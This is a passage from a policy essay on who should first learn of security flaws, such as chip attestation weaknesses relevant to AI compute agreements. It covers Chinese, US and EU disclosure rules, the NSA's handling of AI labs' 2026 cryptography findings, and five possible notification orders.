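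The rules do not seem to have changed. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, shows them in force since 1 September 2021 and lists no amendment. China did amend the parent law in 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the new text. The latest addition is a voluntary code of conduct. The ministry's platform and the first 18 private and academic platforms that collect flaws from researchers announced it on 10 November 2026, according to TMTPost's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约*. The code covers how the platforms register with the authorities, manage their users, and collect, assess and publish flaws.

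Chinese officials say these rules are meant to get flaws repaired. The industry ministry's earlier draft, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019), lists prompt patching and better protection as its aims, and the 2026 code describes the platforms as a link between researchers and manufacturers. Critics abroad see a second purpose. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* argues that the Chinese government will get access to flaws before any other interested party. This is slightly overstated, because the manufacturer may well know first, but the government would usually hear before the product's users and other governments.

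### From the industry ministry to state security

The rules don't require companies to report to an intelligence agency. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced how companies' reports could still reach one.

China's industry ministry must pass reported flaws to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. CNCERT/CC runs the public database CNVD, which gives certain partner organisations early access to the reports it receives. Those partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security and a military contractor that investigators have linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. In an interview with The Record, Cary compared the arrangement to making American companies report flaws to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and then telling the CIA and NSA to become CISA's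 partners.

Cary and Del Rosso do not establish how quickly the industry ministry shares a report, only that it does so "at some point" after receiving it. For a flaw that takes months to repair, a delay of a week or two would make little difference.

The state security ministry also receives flaws through its own database, CNNVD, which had 151 partner companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They based these figures on the minimum each company must provide to remain a partner, not on actual submissions. Of the 103 companies they found on the industry ministry's membership lists, 48 are also CNNVD partners.

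Reasonable evidence indicates that Chinese agencies have used reported flaws for hacking. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that CNNVD was slow to publish serious flaws, in a pattern that suggested state security was using them first. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that files leaked from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, include a discussion of a request to the police ministry for flaws found at a hacking contest. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission concluded that state security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

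The evidence about the 2021 rules is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the rules were a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that earlier fears were justified. But Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend, and nobody has publicly traced an attack to a report a company filed under the rules.

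The system now releases much less information. CNVD published a few hundred industrial control system flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, and ten in 2022. At least one foreign company that reported flaws in its own products to the ministry told Cary and Del Rosso that the ministry sent it nothing in return about flaws others had found in its products. The company was also getting fewer reports from China than before.

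The system may still help defenders. If Chinese security companies can see the reports, which Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm, they can write rules to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso nonetheless advise the United States against copying the system, mainly because companies took only about nine days to patch a flaw in 2018 and 2019, too short a time for a government to do much with a report. The embargoes on the processor flaws Meltdown, Foreshadow and the first part of BadFuse lasted much longer, between 126 and 223 days, so a government that learned of one on the second day would have had months to prepare a defence or an attack.

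### Alibaba and Microsoft

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that many companies use to record what their software does. Alibaba reported it on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. China's industry ministry learned of it from others about two weeks later. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its information-sharing platform. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

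Alibaba had followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, and the rules permitted it to tell the foreign maintainer. Whether it also had to tell the ministry is less clear, because Log4j was not its product, though the ministry could have argued that Alibaba supplied products containing it. Cary and Del Rosso infer from the episode that the authorities expect companies to report flaws in other people's software as well. The penalty was not among the fines that Duan and Xie list. After that, other Chinese companies would have been unwise to treat such reporting as optional just because the rules said "encouraged".

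Microsoft changed its own practice four years later. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies in many countries details of flaws before Microsoft patches them, so that the companies can protect their customers sooner. In July 2025 hackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before Microsoft released patches. Microsoft attributed attacks to Chinese groups, and the programme was suspected as a possible source of leaked details about the flaws.

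In August 2025 Microsoft told Bloomberg that it had restricted what it gave to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Instead of sample attack code, those members would now get a general written description, and only when the patch came out. Microsoft did not confirm that a member had leaked anything, and China denied involvement in the attacks.

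Microsoft's stated test was the law a company is subject to, regardless of the company's conduct. A chip maker could apply the same test to the Chinese server makers it briefs. But computer makers help distribute repairs, which is why Intel told Lenovo, among others, in 2017. A server maker that hears late will also install the repair late, and China's data centres would then produce doubtful attestations for longer.

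### What an American may send to a Chinese ministry

The relevant American rule controls hacking tools more than knowledge of flaws. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, added products related to "intrusion software", software built to get past a computer's defences. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many of which warned that the rule could cripple legitimate security research. The United States then went back to the group and negotiated exemptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the result into American law.

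The most important exemption is for "vulnerability disclosure", which covers communicating a flaw to, or analysing it with, people or organisations responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, in order to resolve it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain how the exemption applies to different kinds of material.

| What the American sends | To a private Chinese company working on the repair | To a Chinese government body |
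|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | No licence | No licence |
| The exploit code itself | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished technical knowledge for developing exploits | No licence | No licence if the body is responsible for the repair or for coordinating it; otherwise a licence |
| Tools specially designed to generate, deliver or control exploits | No licence | A licence, even for disclosure |

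Technical knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure is no longer a "cybersecurity item", and the 2021 rule applies that exemption "regardless of the type of end user". One answer in the FAQs is easy to misread because it states that sending cybersecurity items to a government body in China's country group requires a licence even for vulnerability disclosure. In practice, this requirement applies to the tools. The table also leaves out other American controls, under which a licence may be necessary if the recipient is on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, or if the exploit counts as a military item.

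The definition of a government body is broad. HSF Kramer's *Bureau of Industry Security Issues New Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) warned companies dealing with China that they would have to check whom they were really dealing with. The final version of May 2022 added a long list of examples, as Arnold & Porter's *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception* (2022) explains. The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, includes government research institutes and telecommunications companies in which a government controls at least 25 per cent of the votes. Many Chinese data centres belong to such companies.

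An American manufacturer could therefore file the report that China requires without breaking this rule if it sent only a description of the flaw, which the rule does not control. Unpublished knowledge about developing exploits is exempt only when the purpose is to resolve the flaw, so a manufacturer that sent it would face the harder question of whether the industry ministry really coordinates repairs. The ministry officially has that role, but *Sleight of hand* gives manufacturers reason to think their reports may also reach an intelligence service.

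The United States does not require a similar report to the government. The Bureau states that it would not ask a company for details of an unpatched flaw as a condition of a licence. Cary and Del Rosso note that nobody can compel American companies or researchers to submit flaws to the public numbering system. Agencies such as the NSA follow a separate government process to decide whether to reveal the flaws they know about.

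### Europe's 24-hour warning

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers, not researchers, to report. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that sells digital products in the EU has had 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of them. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The warnings go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is sold.

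Dozens of security experts objected to an earlier draft in an open letter of October 2023. They feared that governments would build up a store of unrepaired flaws, which spies could steal and the governments themselves might use for surveillance. They also thought that early reports would disrupt repairs and discourage researchers from coming forward. The experts wanted an explicit ban on using reported flaws for intelligence and a deadline that ran from the release of a fix. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but let national teams delay passing on a report for security reasons in exceptional cases.

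The European duty is narrower than the Chinese one because it covers only flaws that have been exploited. If a university tells a manufacturer about a flaw and there is no sign that anyone has exploited it, the manufacturer does not yet have to report it. Both the manufacturer and the university may report it voluntarily.

Cheating on an AI agreement might not trigger the duty either. The Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission, and a state that forges attestations on its own chips has that permission. The American export rule has a similar gap, because it withholds its licence exception from anyone who knows that a tool will be used on a system without the owner's authorisation. Both provisions protect owners from intruders, but the owner of the chips may be the one breaking a compute limit.

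Internationally, there is only a voluntary norm. In 2015, a United Nations group of government experts, including Chinese and American ones, agreed that states should encourage responsible reporting of flaws and share information about available remedies. The General Assembly endorsed their report. The norm sets no deadline and does not specify who should be told first, so China can present its two-day rule as responsible reporting, and the United States can do the same for its voluntary system.

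### A Belgian university, an American chip and a Chinese data centre

Suppose researchers at a Belgian university test an American processor they have bought and find that its owner can forge attestations. They tell the manufacturer on Monday, day zero. A Chinese company builds the processor into servers for data centres in China. Nobody has evidence that anyone has used the flaw.

| Party | Must tell | May tell | May not tell |
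|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian university | Nobody | The manufacturer, CERT/CC, Belgian authorities, either rival government, or the public | Nobody about the flaw itself, though EU export controls cover some attack tools |
| American manufacturer | China's industry ministry within two days, if the Chinese rules apply to it | Its customers, CERT/CC and the US government | Nobody about the flaw itself, though some tools for Chinese government bodies need a licence |
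| Chinese server maker, once it knows | The industry ministry within two days, the manufacturer, and its own customers | Chinese authorities generally | Foreigners other than the manufacturer, if it counts as a finder or collector of flaws |
| Chinese data-centre operator, once it knows | Possibly the industry ministry within two days | The manufacturer | The same limit as the server maker |
| China's industry ministry | The police ministry and CNCERT/CC | Other Chinese agencies | No limit in the 2021 rules on passing reports to intelligence agencies |

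Belgian law protects good-faith hackers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions, including promptly notifying the national cybersecurity centre. The protection is for people who probe other people's systems. A university that experiments on its own chip would not normally need it, so the Belgian government may not hear about flaws the university finds.

Most of the uncertainty about day three is over what the manufacturer must report, and by when. Cary and Del Rosso read the Chinese rules as applying to any company that does business in China, and they found a handful of foreign firms reporting flaws in industrial control systems. It is less clear whether an American parent company must report what its engineers learn in California, or whether the duty falls only on its Chinese subsidiary. The company might also argue that the two days start when it has confirmed the flaw, which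 can take a while for a processor.

If the manufacturer files on time, China's industry ministry knows on Wednesday, day two. The police ministry and CNCERT/CC could know by day three, and so could state security, although the industry ministry may take longer to pass the report on. The US government would know only if the manufacturer or the university had chosen to tell it, so it could learn of the flaw after China does, even though the chip maker is on US territory.

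If the manufacturer does not file, probably only the university and the manufacturer know on day three. The Chinese government's next chance to learn of the flaw comes when the manufacturer briefs the server maker, which plainly must report it. If that happens on day 60 of an embargo as long as Foreshadow's, the ministry should know by day 62, with 161 days left before publication. In that time, the 50,000 chips in the earlier example could complete two training runs of 10^26 operations. The manufacturer could postpone the briefing until the repair is ready, as Microsoft now does. This would be easiest for a flaw like the one in Intel's enclaves, which Intel could repair in its own microcode.

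The order would change again if researchers at a Chinese university found the flaw. They could tell the manufacturer and their own government on day zero, but they could not lawfully tell the US government or the EU. If the manufacturer discovered that criminals were already using the flaw on a European company's servers, it would have to warn the EU by day one. European response teams might then learn of the flaw before either of the two states whose agreement depended on the chip.

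## What happens when one government learns first and asks for silence?

American law imposes no general duty to report flaws to the government, but Anthropic and OpenAI reported some in 2026 after their unreleased AI models found weaknesses in cryptography that protects much of the internet. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, asked the companies to stop that research, and the public heard nothing for months. Outside experts suspect that the weaknesses affect a kind of digital signature that many security chips, including Intel's processors, use for attestation.

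### How US agencies decide whether to reveal a flaw

Since 2010 the US government has had a procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal a flaw it has found or bought or to keep it secret for spying, policing or military operations. An "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome. The White House published the charter on 15 November 2017, during the Meltdown embargo.

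A board drawn from ten departments and agencies makes the decisions. Its members are the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the White House budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA is part of the Defense delegation and runs the board's secretariat. When one agency submits a flaw, the others have five working days to say whether it concerns them. The board can vote if it cannot agree, and once a year it reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret.

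Under the charter, members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and operations. They also consider the harm to American companies and foreign relations if it came out that the government had known about the flaw. The board has options short of full disclosure, such as telling users how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or warning allied governments through classified channels.

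The process exempts flaws that the manufacturer or the public already knows about. If a chip maker told the NSA during an embargo that its attestation keys were leaking, the board would not review the flaw, and nothing in the public charter would stop the agency from using it until the repair. A nondisclosure agreement with a supplier can also limit what the board may reveal. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. A classified annex contains further exceptions.

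People have argued for years over whether the process favours secrecy. In 2015 the NSA said that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had passed through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. That figure doesn't show how long the agency used each flaw before disclosing it, or how dangerous the undisclosed flaws were. The best-known case against the agency is a Windows flaw that it kept for about five years and reported to Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its hacking tools. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 used that flaw and disrupted British hospitals. The government later said that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process does favour secrecy.

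No agency has said publicly whether the board considered the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported. The weaknesses may not have qualified, since the companies already knew about them and a piece of mathematics has no manufacturer. But the outcome closely resembled the charter's middle options. The public received instructions without an explanation, and Britain learned more through classified channels.

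### From the summer talks to the December warning

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA privately in the summer that they were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. By this account, they thought they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not yet done so.

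The New York Times reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it (Faisal, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026). Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet" (quoted in int08h, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, 2026).

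A pause in research goes further than an embargo because it also prevents the finders from learning how much cheaper an attack could become or which other systems it might reach.

On the same day as The Information's story, Anthropic published separate cryptographic results that are easy to confuse with the secret ones. They concern lattices, the mathematics behind new "post-quantum" standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic had shown them to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication. The reviewers found that the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*. The secret weaknesses are unrelated to those papers. They are in cryptography already in use and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Independent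 experts could check the lattice results but had only hints about the secret weaknesses.

On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice the same day. According to VandeHei, the government's warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected.

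Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics that had "always existed". The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Keeping the methods secret has an obvious purpose, but in an AI agreement B would need those dates from A to decide which old attestations to discount.

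A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering a right to a "first look" at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking. The agency's other proposals included security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

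A first-look rule would partly resemble China's two-day rule. It would be narrower, covering code-breaking research and not ordinary product flaws. But the report would go straight to an intelligence agency, whereas Chinese law sends companies' reports to the industry ministry first.

### Who was told

Soghoian cites posts by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, saying that the company, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had received a briefing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had not been briefed, and its cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, quotes their guess that there had been a substantial advance in "classical" attacks, which run on ordinary computers. They thought the advance might pose an "immediate but narrow threat"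 to valuable targets from well-equipped states.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that he would not identify the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also endorsed the American assessment. It is not publicly known whether any other ally received a private warning.

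There is no public sign that Washington privately notified China. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relayed Washington's public warning a day later in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026).

| Who | What they are known to have learned | Source |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The companies' progress, from the summer | VandeHei |
| CISA and the White House cyber office | Enough to sign the statement of 2 December | Matishak and Martin |
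| Britain's NCSC | The discovery, through classified channels, on an unknown date | Martin |
| Cloudflare | Received a briefing; content and date unknown | Soghoian |
| Mozilla's cryptographers | Not told what the discoveries were | *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* |
| China | The public warning, by 3 December | Xinhua |

The role of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian cryptography standards, is unclear. The testing office that the companies told is part of NIST, but NIST's only statement, on 3 December, names no algorithm and seems to concern the published lattice papers. Soghoian understands that people who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access if they spoke.

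### What outsiders think is weak

No official source has named an algorithm, so experts have worked from the wording of the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), who maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library, concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

P-256 is the most widely used of these curves in web certificates. A signer chooses a secret number *d* and publishes *Q* = *dG*, the result of adding a fixed point *G* on the curve to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* is easy, but the best published method for recovering *d* from *Q* takes about 2^128 steps, far more than any computer could manage. Anyone who found a much faster method could sign as the key's owner.

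In its guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521. It does not list RSA, an older method that relies on a different mathematical problem, and in a footnote it allows even 2,048-bit RSA where old equipment needs it. This is odd because NIST estimates that P-256 is stronger than 2,048-bit RSA, as Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?*. Garrett also offers an innocent explanation: the NSA may know of old software that is limited to 2,048-bit RSA, but of none that supports P-256 and not P-384. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA does not call any of the listed methods broken, and that none was approved for the operators' networks anyway.

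Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, drew the same conclusion from the same guidance, then added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details. He cautioned that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against real systems. Only the source's claim is independent of the NSA's wording, and nobody else can question the source because it is anonymous.

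The browser makers' behaviour is further evidence. On 3 December Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop trusting website certificates issued under a P-256 key. Google gave no reason, but it had taken part in the talks with the NSA, so its deadline may reflect inside knowledge. Mozilla is also moving away from P-256, but has set no deadline and told Reuters that it had no inside information. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), thought none of this suggested that the companies believed P-256 could be broken in practice today.

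It seems more likely than not that P-256 is weaker than its designers intended. How much weaker is unknown.

### Which attestations use the suspected curve

Petersson (2026) writes in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that P-256 is common in the security chips that store keys in computers and phones. Garrett writes that most such chips in computers more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA.

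Intel's documentation specifies the P-256 curve for the current attestation scheme of its SGX enclaves and of TDX, a newer feature that protects whole virtual machines. The attestation key and the certificates that authenticate it all use P-256, including the root certificate, which is valid until the end of 2049. NVIDIA's AI chips and AMD's SEV-SNP sign with P-384, which the NSA still accepts as a stopgap. An NVIDIA chip working alongside an Intel processor would still depend on P-256 through the processor's report.

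Unlike Foreshadow, a mathematical break would let an attacker forge reports without running code on the chip or even touching it, because the public key is in the certificate that the verifier receives. A could forge its own reports, but B could also forge a report in A's name that seemed to show a violation. A could not disprove that report by pointing to the signature.

The manufacturer's keys would be the most valuable targets. Someone who worked out Intel's root key could certify any number of false attestation keys, so it might be worth spending a lot to break it once. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, reasons similarly about Chrome's deadline, which covers the keys of companies that issue certificates but not those of individual websites. He infers that Google thinks an attack would be expensive, and so worth making only against a key that signs for many others.

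Expense is less of an obstacle to states with large AI data centres. Petersson cites a guess that a new method might need between 2^64 and 2^85 operations, and stresses that it is speculation. A state using a million chips, each performing a billion of these operations a second, would have the key in about five hours at the low end of that range and about 1,200 years at the high end. B would need to know roughly where in that range the real figure lay to judge whether A's Intel attestations were worth anything.

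Attestation keys are also harder to replace than web keys. Hurst says Chrome could set a deadline only 15 weeks away because browsers decide which certificates to trust, most certificates last 90 days and renew automatically, and browsers already accept the alternatives. About a quarter of web certificates depend on a P-256 issuing key, but more than 99 per cent of those would expire before the deadline. Attestation certificates last much longer, and the chip, the manufacturer's service and the verifiers' software would all have to change together.

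An update might be enough for Intel's enclaves, as it was after Foreshadow. A weakness in signatures would not expose the chip's master secret, so a repaired chip could derive a new key for a different algorithm. But if the algorithm is built into the circuits or read-only code, somebody has to replace the hardware. Petersson gives the example of the YubiKey, a small login device whose firmware nobody can update after manufacture. The NSA warns in its guidance that failing to buy quantum-resistant equipment could lead to costly hardware replacement.

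### The argument for telling a government first

When a weakness is in mathematics that the whole internet uses, no small group of companies can fix it quietly, and publishing the method would help every attacker at once. A government can tell thousands of organisations to migrate without explaining why. Keeping the method secret gains time, which is useful if they do migrate. Anthropic and OpenAI say they now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

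Limiting who knows also reduces the risk of theft. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. The companies have since restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "who sees what when" was for the government to decide. VandeHei also approved of the two sides' cooperation, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

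### The argument against it

A rival may be able to do the same research itself, without stealing anything. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Even the companies that kept the secret wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Schneier expected a pause to help for only a few months, until openly available models caught up. A Reuters source said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Chinese models have already helped to find dozens of flaws in proposed encryption standards, so it is plausible that a rival could do this research.

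The warning may also have helped foreign laboratories find the weakness sooner. A laboratory that knows a weakness exists can concentrate on the suspects in the NSA's guidance. Someone defending a network learns much less from the same list. Garrett, for example, could not decide whether to keep a P-256 key in a computer's security chip or a stronger key on a disk, because he did not know how much breaking P-256 would cost. Extracting a key from the chip costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. The key in the chip is still safer if breaking P-256 costs more than that, but the key on the disk may be safer if it costs less.

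Without an official explanation, people also received conflicting advice. Prince recommended assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the warnings. Bitcoin, which depends on a 256-bit curve, lost much of its value. Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into hurried upgrades that bring down important systems. Such mistakes could disrupt attestation too, since a data centre that botched a change of keys might be unable to prove its compliance for weeks.

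Telling one government first also creates suspicion about what it already knew. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had the attack when it dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and warned the public only once AI could reproduce it. The evidence is weak. The NSA attributed the change to the prospect of quantum computers, and Whitehouse called the discovery new, though he may have meant new to the NCSC. But only people with access to classified information can settle the matter, as Soghoian notes, and a rival government is unlikely to believe them.

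### The reverse of 2018

In 2026 American agencies had months of notice, and nobody has reported that any Chinese company heard before the public did. People learned of Meltdown in almost the opposite order, with Lenovo hearing before the Department of Homeland Security.

The kind of flaw explains part of this, since Intel needed computer makers to distribute its fix. The companies' relations with the government probably explain some of the rest. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several AI models, which would give a company good reason to agree when the NSA asks for silence. Both arrangements still left out people who had to make fixes, such as Debian's volunteers in 2018 and Mozilla's cryptographers in 2026.

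B would have more reason to worry about the second arrangement. If the companies told the NSA about the weaknesses during the summer talks, the agency had three to six months before the public warning. That would be enough time for the 50,000 chips in the earlier example to complete one to three training runs of 10^26 operations. A would first have needed a working attack on the attestations, and nobody has shown that one exists. But B could not rule one out, because the companies have withheld the dates and the method, and the NSA has not said what it did with the information.

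## Who should be told first?

People who find a flaw usually first tell whoever can repair it. They then keep asking "who else should I tell?", in the words of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), until the answer is no one. The guide offers no single right answer, and most of its advice is for people who want the flaw repaired. But in the example of two rival states, A and B, the company that can repair the chips is in A, and either state might want the repair delayed.

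### The usual order

Manion told the Senate about three rounds of notice. The original makers hear first because they are best able to fix the flaw. For Meltdown and Spectre, these were Intel, AMD and Arm. Next come companies whose products depend on the flawed part and need their own changes, such as Microsoft and Apple with their operating systems. The third round, which is rare, goes to large cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and emergency response teams. CERT/CC explains that power grids, water systems and hospitals often have to test a patch for longer than other users, so it can help to give them the fix early, or at least tell them that a flaw exists.

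Manion thinks embargoes should be shorter when more parties are involved. Companies work at different speeds, and the original maker usually wants to announce its patch as soon as it is ready, even if that leaves users of other companies' products exposed. Each extra party also adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation told has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the secret in any month. With ten organisations, the risk of a leak over seven months would be about 7 per cent. With a hundred, it would be 50 per cent, and they would have to publish after three weeks to bring it back to 7 per cent.

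Verifiers have no obvious place in this order. Manion's test gives the first notices to those who can remove the flaw or substantially reduce the harm. Verifiers cannot repair a chip, so they seem at best to belong with the operators in the third round, but they can substantially reduce the harm within minutes by refusing to trust the affected reports. By that test, A and B should hear early. However, each is also a prover and could use the explanation to cheat.

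### Five orders compared

Suppose the Belgian university in the earlier example finds that a chip's owner can forge its attestations, and that the repair takes 223 days, the length of the Foreshadow embargo. The table compares five ways of giving notice. "Cheat" means forge attestations, and "spy" means use the flaw against other people's computers, where the flaw allows that. In every case, the manufacturer learns of the flaw on the first day, because only it can write the repair.

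| Who hears first | Who could cheat | Who could spy | Speed of repair | Risk of a public leak | Would the state that hears last accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer alone | Neither state, unless the secret reaches one | The same | Quick start, slower once server makers join | Low at first | B, only if it trusts a company under A's laws |
| The manufacturer's government too | A | A | Little different | Low | B almost certainly would not |
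| Both governments at the same moment | Both, and each knows it | Both, including against other countries | Slower if companies avoid the scheme | Moderate | A and B might; other countries might not |
| A neutral technical body | Neither, unless spies get in | The same | Slightly slower if the body checks the flaw first | Moderate | Probably, if both states helped choose the staff |
| Everyone | Both | Both states, and criminals | Quick start, with more risk of mistakes | No secret remains | Nobody hears last |

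### The manufacturer and its government

The manufacturer can keep a flaw secret for a while. Intel, for example, was able to write the microcode fix for Foreshadow's enclave flaw without outside help. But the manufacturer eventually has to tell server makers, some of them in B. Defense One reported that Manion thought it was nearly impossible to control what foreign firms told their own governments.

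While the manufacturer stays silent, A and B keep trusting reports that someone may already know how to forge. The longer the repair takes, the more likely it is that someone has learned how.

Other manufacturers may have the same flaw without knowing it. FIRST, an international association of response teams, warns in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) that companies sometimes withhold information from competitors to gain an advantage. It also describes httpoxy, a flaw in web-server software that was found in 2001 and rediscovered many times. Nobody investigated widely which programs it affected until 2016, when an attack turned up in real use. The memory-encryption weakness that researchers exploited in 2025 affected both Intel's and AMD's chips, so reporting it to only one company would not have been enough.

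B would also have to trust a company that A can subpoena and whose staff A can recruit.

Telling A's government openly would let response teams prepare accurate advice before publication, which US-CERT had no chance to do in January 2018. Manion knew of no premature disclosure by the three government response teams he named. A's politicians would probably insist on early notice in any case. Senator Bill Nelson called the late notice of Meltdown "just baffling and also inexcusable", and Arm's witness promised the committee more prompt notice in future, according to Nextgov.

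But B would then face a rival that could cheat unsuspected for up to 223 days. A could promise to use the information only for defence, but B would have no way to check. A might reply that China's two-day rule gives B the same early notice of flaws in products from B's own manufacturers. That exchange would be fair if both states relied equally on each other's chips, but B would gain little from it if nearly all the chips come from A.

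### Both governments at once

Telling both states at the same time avoids a period when only one of them knows about the flaw, and it is the easiest order to defend as fair. The main objection is that it gives each government a way to attack systems unrelated to the agreement. If Intel had explained Foreshadow's cloud variant to A and B on the same day, both states' intelligence services could have used it against banks, companies and ministries anywhere until the fix was ready.

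How serious this is depends on the flaw. TEE.fail requires physical access, so a state that learned of it could use it mainly on chips it already owned, which would let it cheat but give it little ability to spy. If a flaw works remotely, I doubt either government could justify giving its rival the details, and third countries would have good reason to object.

It is also hard to ensure that both governments hear at the same moment. The manufacturer's staff know earlier, and A may hear from them informally. The manufacturer may also have promised advance notice to other governments. Manion raised this problem with Microsoft's programme for governments, where it is unclear what happens when sharing agreements conflict.

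Companies might avoid the scheme. Manion expected government involvement to make some of them less willing to take part. Researchers could be put off too. FIRST observes that legal or other coercive pressure, real or perceived, often discourages security research. A finder who dislikes the official route can publish the flaw or sell it. An agreement might therefore work better if it put the duty on the manufacturer, as a condition of selling chips for declared data centres, and left finders free to report as they do now.

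### A neutral technical body

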